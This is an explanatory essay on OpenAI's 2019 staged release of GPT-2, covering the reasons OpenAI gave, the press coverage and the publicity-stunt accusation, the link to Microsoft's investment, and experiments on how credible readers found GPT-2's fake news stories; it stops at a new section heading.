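# GPT-2's Staged Release and the Claim That It Was "Too Dangerous to Release"

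## What did OpenAI hold back, and what reasons did it give?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version because it feared that people would misuse the full one. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI post that introduced the model, does not contain the phrase now associated with the episode, "too dangerous to release". OpenAI's wording was more tentative, and it gave two reasons for holding the model back that are easy to confuse.

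### The model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here x is the text and s₁ to sₙ are its symbols (words or pieces of words) in order. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 symbols and can process up to 1,024 at once. To generate text, a user supplies an opening, and the program repeatedly picks a likely next symbol and adds it to the text.

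Training runs real text through the program and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to give a higher probability to the words that actually come next. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size, and GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. Its training text, WebText, was 40 gigabytes from about 8 million web pages. To choose the pages, the team collected links with at least three points from users of the forum site Reddit, an easy way to estimate whether people found a page worth reading. GPT-2's parameter count and amount of training text were both more than ten times those of its predecessor, GPT.

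The paper's scientific interest was that GPT-2 could translate, summarise and answer questions a little without being trained for those tasks, and that larger versions did better. It beat the previous best results on seven of eight standard tests of word prediction without being trained on them. On one, which involves predicting the last word of a passage from a long stretch of context, it scored 63%, against 59% for the previous record and over 95% for people. It did poorly on more practical tasks. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, where systems with a search component managed 30 to 50%, and its summaries of news articles barely outscored three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues wrote that, for practical purposes, its performance on tasks it had not been trained for was "still far from use-able".

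GPT-2's prose drew the most attention. In the best-known sample, the researchers gave the model two sentences about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. It continued for nine paragraphs in the style of a news report, quoting an invented biologist, Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, but it also described the unicorns as having four horns each. The researchers had picked this sample from ten. OpenAI estimated that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model did worse on technical subjects. Its typical faults were repetition, sudden changes of topic and physically impossible events such as fires burning under water.

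That hit rate affects how dangerous the model could be. Someone who wants one fake article can generate ten and discard nine, but someone who wants ten thousand, with nobody reading them first, has a harder time. OpenAI expected, however, that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of texts, would give users more control. It gave the example of a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which could write reviews for a given star rating and product category.

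### What OpenAI published and what it kept

Training a model produces a file of parameter values, called its weights. Creating this file takes data, skill and a great deal of computing, but using it takes much less. Anyone with a copy can run the model or fine-tune it for their own purposes without the developer's knowledge. They can also share copies, which the developer cannot recall.

OpenAI (2024) explained in a comment to the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, that a developer who keeps the weights and offers a model through an online service can cut off a user who turns out to be a criminal. OpenAI and Microsoft had done this to state-backed hackers who were using later models. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without going through OpenAI. In 2019, OpenAI could therefore publish a withheld model whenever it liked,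 but it could not withdraw a published one. This gives a developer in doubt a reason to wait, though it doesn't settle how long to wait or whether the doubt is well founded.

On 14 February OpenAI published the technical paper, the code for generating text from a trained model, and the smallest of the four models it had trained. This model was the same size as the original GPT and had about a thirteenth as many parameters as the largest of the four. OpenAI withheld the three larger models, the WebText dataset and the training code. The paper uses the name GPT-2 only for the largest model, which is how OpenAI could write that it was "not releasing the trained model" while releasing a smaller one.

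A competent team could learn from the paper how the model was designed and how OpenAI had gathered the text. The team would still have to collect the text again, write the training code and pay for the computing. OpenAI had made copying slower and more expensive but had not tried to make it impossible. It acknowledged in the announcement that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the results and publish them.

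### The feared misuses

OpenAI named four ways in which people might use such a model for harm:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating others online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, that is, messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money

People already did all of these things by hand, but OpenAI argued that results like these, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, were lowering the cost of fake content and disinformation campaigns. It added that political actors were already using automated tools, false accounts and paid teams to harass people online. It proposed general remedies. The public would have to become more sceptical of online text, governments should monitor the spread and abilities of AI systems more systematically, and politicians might consider penalties for misuse. The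 benefits it listed alongside the four misuses were writing assistants, better dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition.

OpenAI did not base the list on measurements. It introduced the list with the words "we can also imagine", and did not estimate how much cheaper a campaign would become or who was likely to run one. Nine months later, OpenAI's final report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), acknowledged that the company had been unsure how best to characterise the risk of disinformation when it first raised it. OpenAI based its February decision on how the samples looked and on general reasoning about costs. This is weak evidence that the model was dangerous, though it better supports a delay that OpenAI could end at any time.

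OpenAI also qualified its decision in the announcement. It called the decision "an experiment", wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. On the small model's download page, OpenAI wrote that it had released only this version "for now".

OpenAI had expected to publish less of its research before it announced GPT-2. Nearly a year earlier, it had issued its Charter, which set out principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter said that OpenAI published most of its AI research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. OpenAI quoted this passage in its February post and said GPT-2 might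 be an early instance of such concerns. It had therefore thought about the problem before it had a model to promote, but it may also have been readier than others to see the problem in a new model.

### Buying time and rehearsing

One of OpenAI's two reasons for withholding the model was to gain time. OpenAI believed the strategy "limits the initial set of organizations" able to reproduce and publish the work, and gives AI researchers longer to discuss the implications of such systems. Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that OpenAI would use the time to study the risks of each size of model before releasing the next, while other researchers looked for ways to reduce misuse and the public got used to mistrusting what it reads "a little more".

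OpenAI also justified the decision as practice for the field. It argued that, whether or not this particular decision was right, AI researchers would eventually need publication norms, meaning shared expectations about what to publish, when and to whom. Biologists and computer security researchers had debated such norms for years, and OpenAI hoped GPT-2 would give AI researchers a case to debate.

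The announcement gives these two reasons in neighbouring paragraphs without separating them, and both involve a discussion among researchers. But their success depended on different facts. Buying time was worthwhile only if the full model would have enabled harm that the small one did not, if nobody else published an equivalent in the meantime, and if somebody did something useful with the delay. The rehearsal could succeed without any of that, as long as other laboratories learned something from it and observers understood that withholding the model was partly a rehearsal.

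Much of the later quarrel comes from judging one of OpenAI's two justifications by a test that suits the other. Evidence that GPT-2 did little harm greatly weakens the case for buying time but hardly affects the case for practice. Evidence that laboratories became more thoughtful about release would vindicate the case for practice, even if GPT-2 was never a threat. Giving both reasons was also convenient for OpenAI, since a harmless outcome could not by itself prove the decision wrong. Critics at the time were not satisfied, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

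### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI called its approach an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means keeping a software flaw quiet until defenders have had time to repair it. It fit GPT-2 only loosely, because there was no single flaw to repair. The closest equivalents to a patch were tools for detecting machine-written text and a more wary public.

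OpenAI did not use the name "staged release" until May, when it updated the original post. It defined the term as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with pauses for people to assess each model and the effects of releasing it. It also introduced partnership-based sharing, giving selected researchers in AI and security the two largest models before the public received them.

In November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI "chose a staged release process" and began it with the small model in February. That accurately describes what happened, but what OpenAI published at the time offers less evidence that it was the original plan. The February post gave no schedule and did not commit to releasing a larger model, although the words "for now" and the promised review after six months left that possibility open.

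ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) dates the last of the four releases to Tuesday, 5 November.

| Date (2019) | Model | Parameters, first count | Parameters, corrected count | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Small | 117 million | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | Medium | 345 million | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of WebText |
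| August | Large | 762 million | 774 million | Template for a model-sharing agreement, first version of the report on the release |
| 5 November | Full | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | A detector for GPT-2's text, final version of the report |

The two columns of parameter counts describe the same four models. OpenAI explained in a note to programmers that its original counts "were wrong due to an error", and it used the corrected ones from August. Older articles therefore refer to a 117M or 345M model and newer ones to a 124M or 355M model, and a reader could easily mistake these for separate releases. OpenAI kept the round figure of 1.5 billion for the full model.

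OpenAI's reasons changed during the staged release. In May it judged that the medium model carried more risk of misuse than the small one but substantially less than the full one, and that many others could already train something similar. It had also considered how easily people of varying skill could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human help this took, what uses it had seen in practice, and how much demand there was for the models for harmless purposes. It admitted it was still uncertain about some of these factors. In August OpenAI planned to release the full model "in a few months", unless a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason not to.

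By November, further delay could gain little time. OpenAI itself noted that other developers had released larger language models since August, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It kept to its plan anyway, and its stated reason for at least the last part of the delay was to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

### OpenAI's later explanations

OpenAI's later accounts of its reasons do not quite agree. In its 2024 comment to the NTIA, the company gave an explanation close to its original one. It said that the model had seemed useful, that it had been unsure whether the model would also help with things like phishing, and that it released the full weights once it had seen no significant misuse.

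A year later, OpenAI shifted the emphasis in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. OpenAI said it had since come to see progress as continuous and to favour "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them.

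Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, publicly objected to OpenAI's new account of it. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage asked how much of the caution had rested on a belief in a sudden leap to AGI, and answered, "None of it." In his view, the release was an early case of iterative deployment, with a larger model and new lessons at each step, and the new account made the caution look as if it came from a discarded theory.

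Brundage was defending his own work, but the 2019 announcement mostly supports him. It does not mention AGI, and it lists ordinary harms that OpenAI thought were possible with the model it had. The company's later account also has some support in the text, because OpenAI wrote that it expected such concerns to grow and wanted the field to start preparing. Practice was a stated purpose from the start, but the announcement does not describe it as practice for a sudden leap, even if some staff privately thought of it that way.

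Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Our principles* that the anxiety about releasing GPT-2's weights was, in retrospect, "a misplaced worry". But he credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment, which he ranked among the most important things it had worked out. In effect, he gave up the argument that OpenAI had needed to buy time, but claimed that the staged release had succeeded as a rehearsal. However, the success he described was a strategy for OpenAI's own use, whereas in 2019 the company had hoped for norms that AI researchers in general would share.

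## Was the decision a publicity stunt?

OpenAI sought press coverage for GPT-2 and received a great deal of it. Its staff also appear to have worried about the model in private, months before any journalist had heard of it. The charge that the company withheld GPT-2 for publicity has a real basis in the announcement, but it also drew on the phrase "too dangerous to release," which OpenAI had not written.

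### Where the phrase came from

On 14 February 2019, the day of the announcement, a Guardian headline reported GPT-2's creators as saying it "may be too dangerous to release". The Independent dropped the "may be" a day later in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), which attributed to OpenAI the flat claim that the software was too dangerous to make public. The OpenAI statements quoted further down the article are milder. They explain that OpenAI released a smaller version because of "concerns" about people using language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. Cockburn also quoted OpenAI's own estimate of how often the model failed, so anyone who read to the end got a fairer picture. Wired's headline called GPT-2 "too dangerous to make public" without attributing the judgement to anyone.

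By November, the phrase "too dangerous to release" was being attributed to OpenAI. The Verge covered the release of the full model in *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). The article itself is more careful than its headline, reporting that experts had warned of malicious uses and that OpenAI had held back the full model because it feared them.

The paraphrase "too dangerous to release" had some basis, because a company that withholds a model for fear of misuse has judged release too risky, at least for the moment. But the phrase leaves out OpenAI's stated doubt about its decision and suggests a settled finding about GPT-2 in particular. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reports that OpenAI objected on both counts. The company had meant journalists to understand that it could not be sure the model was safe, not that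 it knew the model was dangerous, and it was more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

OpenAI's wording partly supports this defence. The sentence about deceptive and abusive language refers to "large language models" in general. But OpenAI opened the same post by saying that it was not releasing the trained model because of concerns about malicious applications, and headline writers could hardly be expected to lead with the qualifications. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, does not remember the message as especially tentative either. Five years later, when he worked at the rival company Anthropic, he wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had made "some very confident claims" and that some of the implications it described were "quite dire".

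### What reporters received

Before the announcement, OpenAI emailed selected journalists who had agreed to publish nothing until a set time. Such embargoes are routine for companies and scientific journals, and this one explains why so many stories appeared at once. According to The Next Web, about half of the email concerned GPT-2 and half concerned the ethics of releasing AI models in general. The outlet thought these were separate stories and blamed much of the confusion on OpenAI's decision to combine them.

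Nolan reports that some news organisations also received limited access to a demonstration version of the model. Most researchers had no such access. Five days after the announcement, Matt Gardner, who studied language processing at the Allen Institute for AI, complained on Twitter that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model, although journalists had. He concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up. Another researcher asked colleagues to reflect on the fact that reporters had known about the work before other scientists did.

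This is the hardest part of OpenAI's conduct to defend. The company had a reason not to send the weights to dozens of universities, since any of them might leak the file. That reason does not apply to a demonstration, because the model stays on OpenAI's computers. If it was safe to give a newspaper columnist this kind of access, it would have been safe to give it to a linguistics professor too. OpenAI hoped to start a debate among AI researchers about publication norms, yet it did not announce a way to share the larger models with any of them until May.

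OpenAI had a reason to brief the press that had nothing to do with money. It wanted the public to become warier of online text and governments to monitor AI more closely, and neither group reads technical papers. A member of its policy team later told an interviewer that AI researchers were a key part of any answer to the publishing question, but not clearly the people who had to solve misuse as a whole. This explains why OpenAI paid attention to reporters, but not why it left researchers out.

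Nobody seems to have measured the coverage. The Next Web refers to dozens of outlets that called the system too dangerous. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning academic, wrote in a February 2019 blog post that nearly every news website had run some version of the story within days. He thought that, for people who followed the field, it may briefly have been bigger news than President Trump's declaration of a national emergency that week. These are the impressions of irritated observers. Still, GPT, the model OpenAI had published in 2018, had attracted hardly any attention outside the field.

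It is hard to say how much of the extra attention came from OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. GPT-2 wrote much better than its predecessor, and the unicorn story would have drawn attention by itself. But The Next Web found that few outlets covered the research as research, and that the decision immediately became the story. Six months later, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) said OpenAI had "catapulted itself into the public eye".

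### The accusation

Almost at once, critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the general reaction on 15 February as a mixture of amazement and concern. But most of the academic specialists in language processing who commented thought that GPT-2 was nothing special and did not deserve the coverage, and that OpenAI's only reason for withholding the model was to generate media hype.

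Together, these complaints suggest that if GPT-2 was ordinary, other laboratories would soon have something like it, so withholding it would protect nobody and OpenAI could gain only attention. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company on Twitter of using the danger as clickbait. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should stop having babies.

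Lipton made the case at greater length. He mocked OpenAI's "puffy press release", with its animation of dancing text, and wrote that the research was mainstream. He considered it good work, but the kind of step that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might have taken within a month or two. He also noted that OpenAI's blog had earlier won coverage in the New York Times for a finding he found unsurprising, that a learning system given the wrong objective will learn behaviour its designers don't want. He thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the GPT-2 coverage too, because the big stories appeared at the same time as its blog post.

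Lipton found it plausible that GPT-2's fake articles had genuinely worried OpenAI's staff, who often spoke about AI falling into the wrong hands. He shared some of that concern. He had regarded machine-written text as a risk to society since 2015, when he trained a neural network to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He disagreed with OpenAI about how new GPT-2 was and objected to how the company had presented it.

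Lipton's concession exposes a gap in the argument by elimination. OpenAI's purpose can't be reliably inferred from what the decision could achieve, because people often act on plans that won't work. OpenAI may have overestimated its lead, or it may have valued even a short delay. One reader commented under Lipton's post that OpenAI had acknowledged that others could reproduce the model and had given its reasons for waiting anyway. Lipton replied that trying to answer an objection was different from answering it convincingly, and that a PR stunt was the wrong way to have a serious discussion. By then he was mostly criticising OpenAI's judgement, which doesn't establish that the company acted in bad faith.

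Another reader, who directed a communication research centre at Northwestern University, argued that GPT-2 was news. He had published papers on machine learning in the 1980s but had not known that computers could now produce such long and coherent passages. He suggested that progress that looked routine to specialists could reasonably astonish everyone else, and that Lipton might have lost sight of how remarkable the systems had become. If he was right, GPT-2 would have made the news even without a publicity campaign.

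It is unclear how many people believed the accusation. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a 2019 post, describes the publicity-stunt theory as the main response in news reports and on Twitter, but notes that these select heavily for anger and for complaints about broken norms. An AI publication urged OpenAI in an open letter to release the model, arguing that its importance outweighed the risks. According to Nolan, Miles Brundage has since claimed that many security experts thanked OpenAI for its caution, though Brundage did not name them. Other researchers judged the decision separately from the publicity. One wrote that OpenAI had been right to hold back the larger model but had explained its reasons badly, and to the wrong audience. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt to design a gradual release process but questioned "whether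 all the fanfare was warranted".

### Why the warning sounded like a boast

Any laboratory that withheld a model would have met some of this suspicion, however sincere it was. To justify withholding a model, a laboratory has to identify something the model can do that is both risky and new. If other people's models can already do it, withholding one more makes no difference. But novelty also earns scientific credit, so a laboratory that says it has created a new danger is also implying that it has created something new, and its competitors will notice that implied claim first.

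OpenAI warned about the ability it had most reason to be proud of. GPT-2's clear advantage was in writing long passages. Language models can also classify and search text, which would be useful to a government that wanted to monitor its citizens' messages. But withholding GPT-2 on those grounds would have achieved little, because BERT, which Google had published in 2018, was about as good at such work.

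AI researchers were quick to notice such claims. Their field usually advances by small steps spread over many papers, so it is hard to say which paper makes an ability dangerous. One researcher joked that GPT-2 was now dangerous because its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 0.8 points below the previous record on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. University researchers also resented the big industrial laboratories for marketing their papers better and collecting more than their share of citations. In their view, OpenAI was taking credit for a result that many groups had made possible.

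The critics also had the field's reputation to think about. Many AI researchers try to play down the speed of progress in public because they fear that inflated hopes will end in disappointment and a collapse in funding, as in the slumps known as "AI winters". One compared each exaggeration to running up credit-card debt against the public's trust. Telling people that current systems are unreliable fits this habit, whereas OpenAI presented progress itself as a source of risk. The critics therefore had professional interests at stake, as OpenAI did, but this does not make them wrong about how original GPT-2 was, which they could judge far better than most journalists.

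The announcement's boastful tone is very weak evidence of motive, because OpenAI would have had to describe its model as new and powerful whether it was worried about misuse or cynically seeking publicity. Its staff's actions before they had an audience are better evidence.

### What OpenAI's staff discussed

In February 2018, a year before the announcement, a group made up largely of academics and OpenAI employees published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report noted how quickly new AI methods spread, and raised but did not settle the question of whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay findings for security reasons. Soon afterwards, OpenAI published its Charter, which predicted that safety concerns would reduce publishing. One of the report's authors, who worked at OpenAI, later remarked that it was easier to talk about publication norms than to do something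 about them.

Several OpenAI employees described what happened next in pseudonymous research interviews in 2020 and 2021. According to a senior member of staff, people throughout the company tried out GPT-2 during 2018, as they did with most things OpenAI developed. Some began to think of it as "deepfakes for text", after the technique for faking video. Staff were unsure whether to worry, and the senior employee admitted to being as confused as anyone. Colleagues' advice included not releasing the model before the US midterm elections in November 2018. Another employee mentioned the political background, particularly the misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections.

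Concern grew as training continued and the model improved. Around December 2018 or January 2019, the senior employee used a laptop in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. The employee posted samples to colleagues and told them which had come out on the first attempt, so that nobody would think they were cherry-picked. These samples alarmed people more than the earlier ones had.

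The remark about the midterms is strong evidence that the decision was not purely a publicity stunt. Some OpenAI staff were proposing to quietly hold GPT-2 back until after the vote in autumn 2018, when nobody outside the company was waiting for it. That delay would have earned no headlines, so a desire for publicity doesn't explain the proposal.

The senior employee said that OpenAI had wanted to withhold the model partly because of potential misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing", to see what would happen if a laboratory took a stand against the default. The employee argued that unless laboratories began changing their habits while it still looked like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter a great deal. A colleague on the policy team also spoke of symbolism. Clark had made a similar point to MIT Technology Review in August 2019, saying that the field would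 need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them where none existed.

A rival's plans also influenced the decision. In January 2019, a blog post by Google researchers about a model called Transformer-XL listed generating realistic, long articles among its exciting potential applications. OpenAI's staff read it, concluded that other people would soon be discussing the same ability without any warning attached, and wanted to frame the subject first. This was a publicity motive in a plain sense, because a company can only frame a subject if people listen. But the senior employee described the aim as influencing how people would talk about text generation, which is different from selling a product, and OpenAI had no commercial product to sell in February 2019.

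Being first helped OpenAI achieve both of its stated aims in withholding GPT-2. If Google had already released a comparable system in the ordinary way, withholding GPT-2 would not have bought any time, and a rehearsal would have attracted much less interest. OpenAI would also have lost the credit for the advance, and the interviews cannot show how much that mattered to the people involved.

These accounts come from people looking back on a decision they had defended, but they spoke under pseudonyms and so had less to gain from flattering themselves. Some of what they admitted is unflattering, including the race to frame the subject before Google did and the confusion about whether there was anything to fear. Their account of the worry also matches what OpenAI's staff had written before GPT-2 was finished. The messages the senior employee sent to colleagues that winter would be better evidence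 than anyone's memory of them.

The interviews also show how little OpenAI had worked out before it went to the press. In April 2019, two months after the headlines, a member of the policy team alarmed the senior employee by pointing out that the company had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger models. Clark similarly wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had not run enough experiments to justify each misuse on its list, which had made its thinking harder to understand or trust. People who had made up the danger would be unlikely to panic about how little they knew of it. Their worry was real, but OpenAI took it to the press before it had the evidence to support it.

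### The money

OpenAI was also about to need investors. In March 2019, within weeks of the announcement, the nonprofit created a for-profit arm, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. A new legal structure takes more than a few weeks to design, so OpenAI's leaders presumably knew on 14 February that they would soon be asking for large sums. Many onlookers concluded that the decision was a publicity stunt to attract investors.

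*OpenAI Under Fire*, an account of the criticism that followed, shows that suspicion had spread to OpenAI's limit on investors' returns in the new arm, set at 100 times their money. Critics called the limit a ploy because it encouraged people to expect returns large enough to need limiting. They also accused the company of overdramatising GPT-2 by withholding code to prevent misuse, which similarly suggested that the model was powerful enough to need restricting.

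The journalist Karen Hao, whose later book describes these months inside the company, gives a more detailed account of how GPT-2 helped bring in Microsoft's money. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other executives already favoured an initial investment, but Bill Gates was unconvinced. OpenAI's systems for playing the video game Dota 2 and controlling a robotic hand had not impressed him, because he wanted an AI model that could digest books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions. In April 2019 a small group of OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an improved version of GPT-2. It was still far from what he wanted, but it won him over just enough for the deal to go ahead.

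If Hao's account is right, GPT-2 mattered to the Microsoft deal, but it is not clear that the warning did. Gates responded to what the model could do in a private demonstration, which OpenAI could have given him even if it had not alarmed the newspapers two months before. The coverage may have helped by making OpenAI's name familiar or by making Microsoft's executives feel they were investing in something important, but nothing in Hao's account suggests that it changed anyone's mind.

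Hao also reports an argument inside OpenAI about what to build next. Some staff saw that larger language models might worsen the dangers the company had warned about with GPT-2. Dario Amodei, who co-led the team that developed the model and later co-founded Anthropic, agreed that the problem existed. But he argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible and not release them immediately, because this would lengthen its lead over other developers. Sam Altman agreed. Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, supported the plan partly because he wanted to keep raising the company's profile.

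This exchange is awkward for both sides of the dispute. The people in it treated the danger as real in a private meeting, where someone running a stunt would have no need to pretend. But their concern became a reason to build faster, and it coexisted easily with a colleague's interest in publicity. Anyone who had inferred from the February headlines that OpenAI was frightened enough to stop would have been wrong.

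Hao had already criticised OpenAI's candour in a magazine profile. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summarises her finding of "a misalignment between what the company publicly espouses" and how it worked in private. Many of the people she interviewed said the company was preoccupied with secrecy and its image. That is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's official explanations, but evidence about the company's general character does not directly show what its staff believed about GPT-2 in the winter of 2018–19.

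### Seeking, foreseeing and profiting

Most people who called the decision a publicity stunt meant that OpenAI had invented its fears. The phrase can also mean that OpenAI wanted attention, knew it would get it, or benefited from it. Any of these could be true even if the fears were real, and the evidence for each is different.

OpenAI plainly sought publicity. It chose reporters, set an embargo, let some of them try the model, and published a post written for people outside the field. It needed publicity for its decision to work as a symbolic act and to make the public warier of machine-written text. The interviews and earlier documents suggest that OpenAI wanted attention mainly for its warning and its example of caution. It probably also wanted credit and prominence, since it was competing with Google. But the idea that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in order to get into the newspapers fits poorly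 with the private alarm over the samples and the talk of waiting until after the midterms.

OpenAI's handling of its next model, GPT-3, is weak further evidence against the idea that the decision was a publicity stunt. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without fanfare in May 2020, although the model was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. If the company preferred to advertise through alarm, it had a very good opportunity to do so again. But by then OpenAI had Microsoft's money and knew what other researchers thought of its approach with GPT-2, so the comparison proves little.

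The company also foresaw much of the trouble. The senior employee recalled expecting the reaction to be awful for everyone, and insisted that staff had not been naive. It is less clear whether they foresaw the particular distortion, but they should have. Clark had managed OpenAI's communications before taking over policy, and the press had already produced a well-known story about a Facebook AI so dangerous that its makers had to shut it down for inventing its own language, which was also untrue. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press "whether intentional or not". A charge of carelessness is easier to support than one of deceit. OpenAI put its doubts in writing, but it sent journalists a single email that combined a model, a refusal to release it and a list of frightening uses, and left them to find the doubts themselves.

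GPT-2 made OpenAI famous well beyond the field, probably in large part because the company withheld the model. But OpenAI also lost standing among researchers, many of whom saw the release, in Clark's summary, as "weird marketing for a trinket" or as a betrayal of the openness in the company's name. There is less evidence that the warning helped OpenAI financially. Critics were right that the company needed investors, but they could not have known in 2019 how the Microsoft deal had come about. According to the best available account, a demonstration of the model in Seattle won over the last sceptic, and he would have found it just as persuasive if OpenAI had put GPT-2 on the internet in February.

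## How dangerous did GPT-2 turn out to be?

Most testing of GPT-2 took place during the nine months of its staged release, when outside researchers found that it could write news stories most readers believed and propaganda in the style of four extremist movements. Yet there is no well-documented case of anyone using GPT-2 for a propaganda, spam or fraud campaign, either in those months or in the seven years since. People could have used GPT-2 to cause some of the harm OpenAI had described, but hardly anyone seems to have wanted to.

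### Fake news about a North Korean ship

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, a campaigner for digital rights, tested whether readers would believe GPT-2's news stories. In the summer of 2019 they gave the medium model the first two paragraphs of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. The model wrote 20 continuations, and Kreps and McCain picked the three most convincing. They recruited 500 people online, who each read the two genuine paragraphs followed by either the rest of the article or one of the three continuations.

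Kreps and McCain reported in Foreign Affairs (also published in Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*) that 83% of people who read the real article called it credible, compared with 72% for the most credible GPT-2 continuation and 58% for the least credible. About a quarter of the real article's readers said they would share it on social media, and about the same proportion said so of the least credible continuation.

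These figures describe GPT-2 with human help. Kreps and McCain showed readers only three of the 20 outputs, and every story opened with two paragraphs of real journalism. They made both choices to imitate a campaign in which a person writes the false opening, the program fills in the rest, and the person throws away the nonsense. That is a realistic way to use a model, but the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-2 would serve a campaign that needed thousands of articles.

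The editing was less strict than it sounds, though. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) later published this experiment with two others in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. They explain in the appendix that they filtered out stories with obvious errors, such as one that wandered from Kim Jong Un to a green Easter cake. Their other examples are a nonexistent congressional committee and a claim that "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, stands for the initials of Kim's father. But both of those errors appear in the stories that the appendix reprints as the ones respondents read. Most readers of those stories still called them credible.

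Kreps and McCain repeated the exercise with the two larger models. Solaiman and colleagues reported that hand-picked stories from both scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real article, while those from the medium model averaged about 66%.

A follow-up test in October 2019 used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, using only the first sentence of the same article as a prompt. A short program cut stray advertising text and unfinished last sentences but did not discard any stories. For each model, about 200 people each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale of 1 to 10.

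| Model | Parameters | Average credibility (1 to 10) | Gain over the model before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| Large | 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| Full | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

With so few readers, chance could easily explain the last gain. The full model did produce more very convincing stories, with 19 of its readers giving top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the large model. It averaged a little under 3 out of 4 per question, which is respectable for a program working without supervision. But nobody in this test read the real article, so the scores can't be used to measure how far GPT-2 fell short of a journalist, and can't be compared with the 83% from the summer.

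Readers' comments help explain why the three models scored so similarly. The larger models made fewer factual mistakes, but readers cared less about accuracy than plausibility and often explained the mistakes away. One reader, however, objected that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Several others suspected "fake news", but none said a machine had written the text.

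Anyone who wanted to fake news articles had been able to download the large model since August, so in November OpenAI had to judge only how much the full model would add. OpenAI said the results made it "more inclined" to publish the full model, because its text seemed only slightly more credible.

That reasoning is sound for the November release, but it depends on accepting the August release as the baseline. The bigger increase in credibility was between the medium and large models, and OpenAI published the large one about two months before anyone measured that increase. In August it had the hand-picked result from the summer, which OpenAI said made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. Comparing each model only with the previous one can also miss a large increase in risk made up of several small ones, none of which looks risky.

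In another experiment, Kreps and colleagues had people read stories by the full model about migrants heading for the US border. Readers' party loyalties affected whether they believed the stories, but reading them did little to change anyone's views on policy. Miles Brundage, one of the three authors, worked at OpenAI, which had provided early access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement. Kreps paid for the research personally.

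Kreps and McCain did not find this reassuring. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they pointed out that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which was behind much of the online propaganda around the 2016 US election, had tried to harden people's opinions rather than change them. A flood of machine-written noise might also make people stop listening to the news. Both effects are plausible, but they would show up only over months and across many stories, so a survey about one article could not detect them.

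### Propaganda to order

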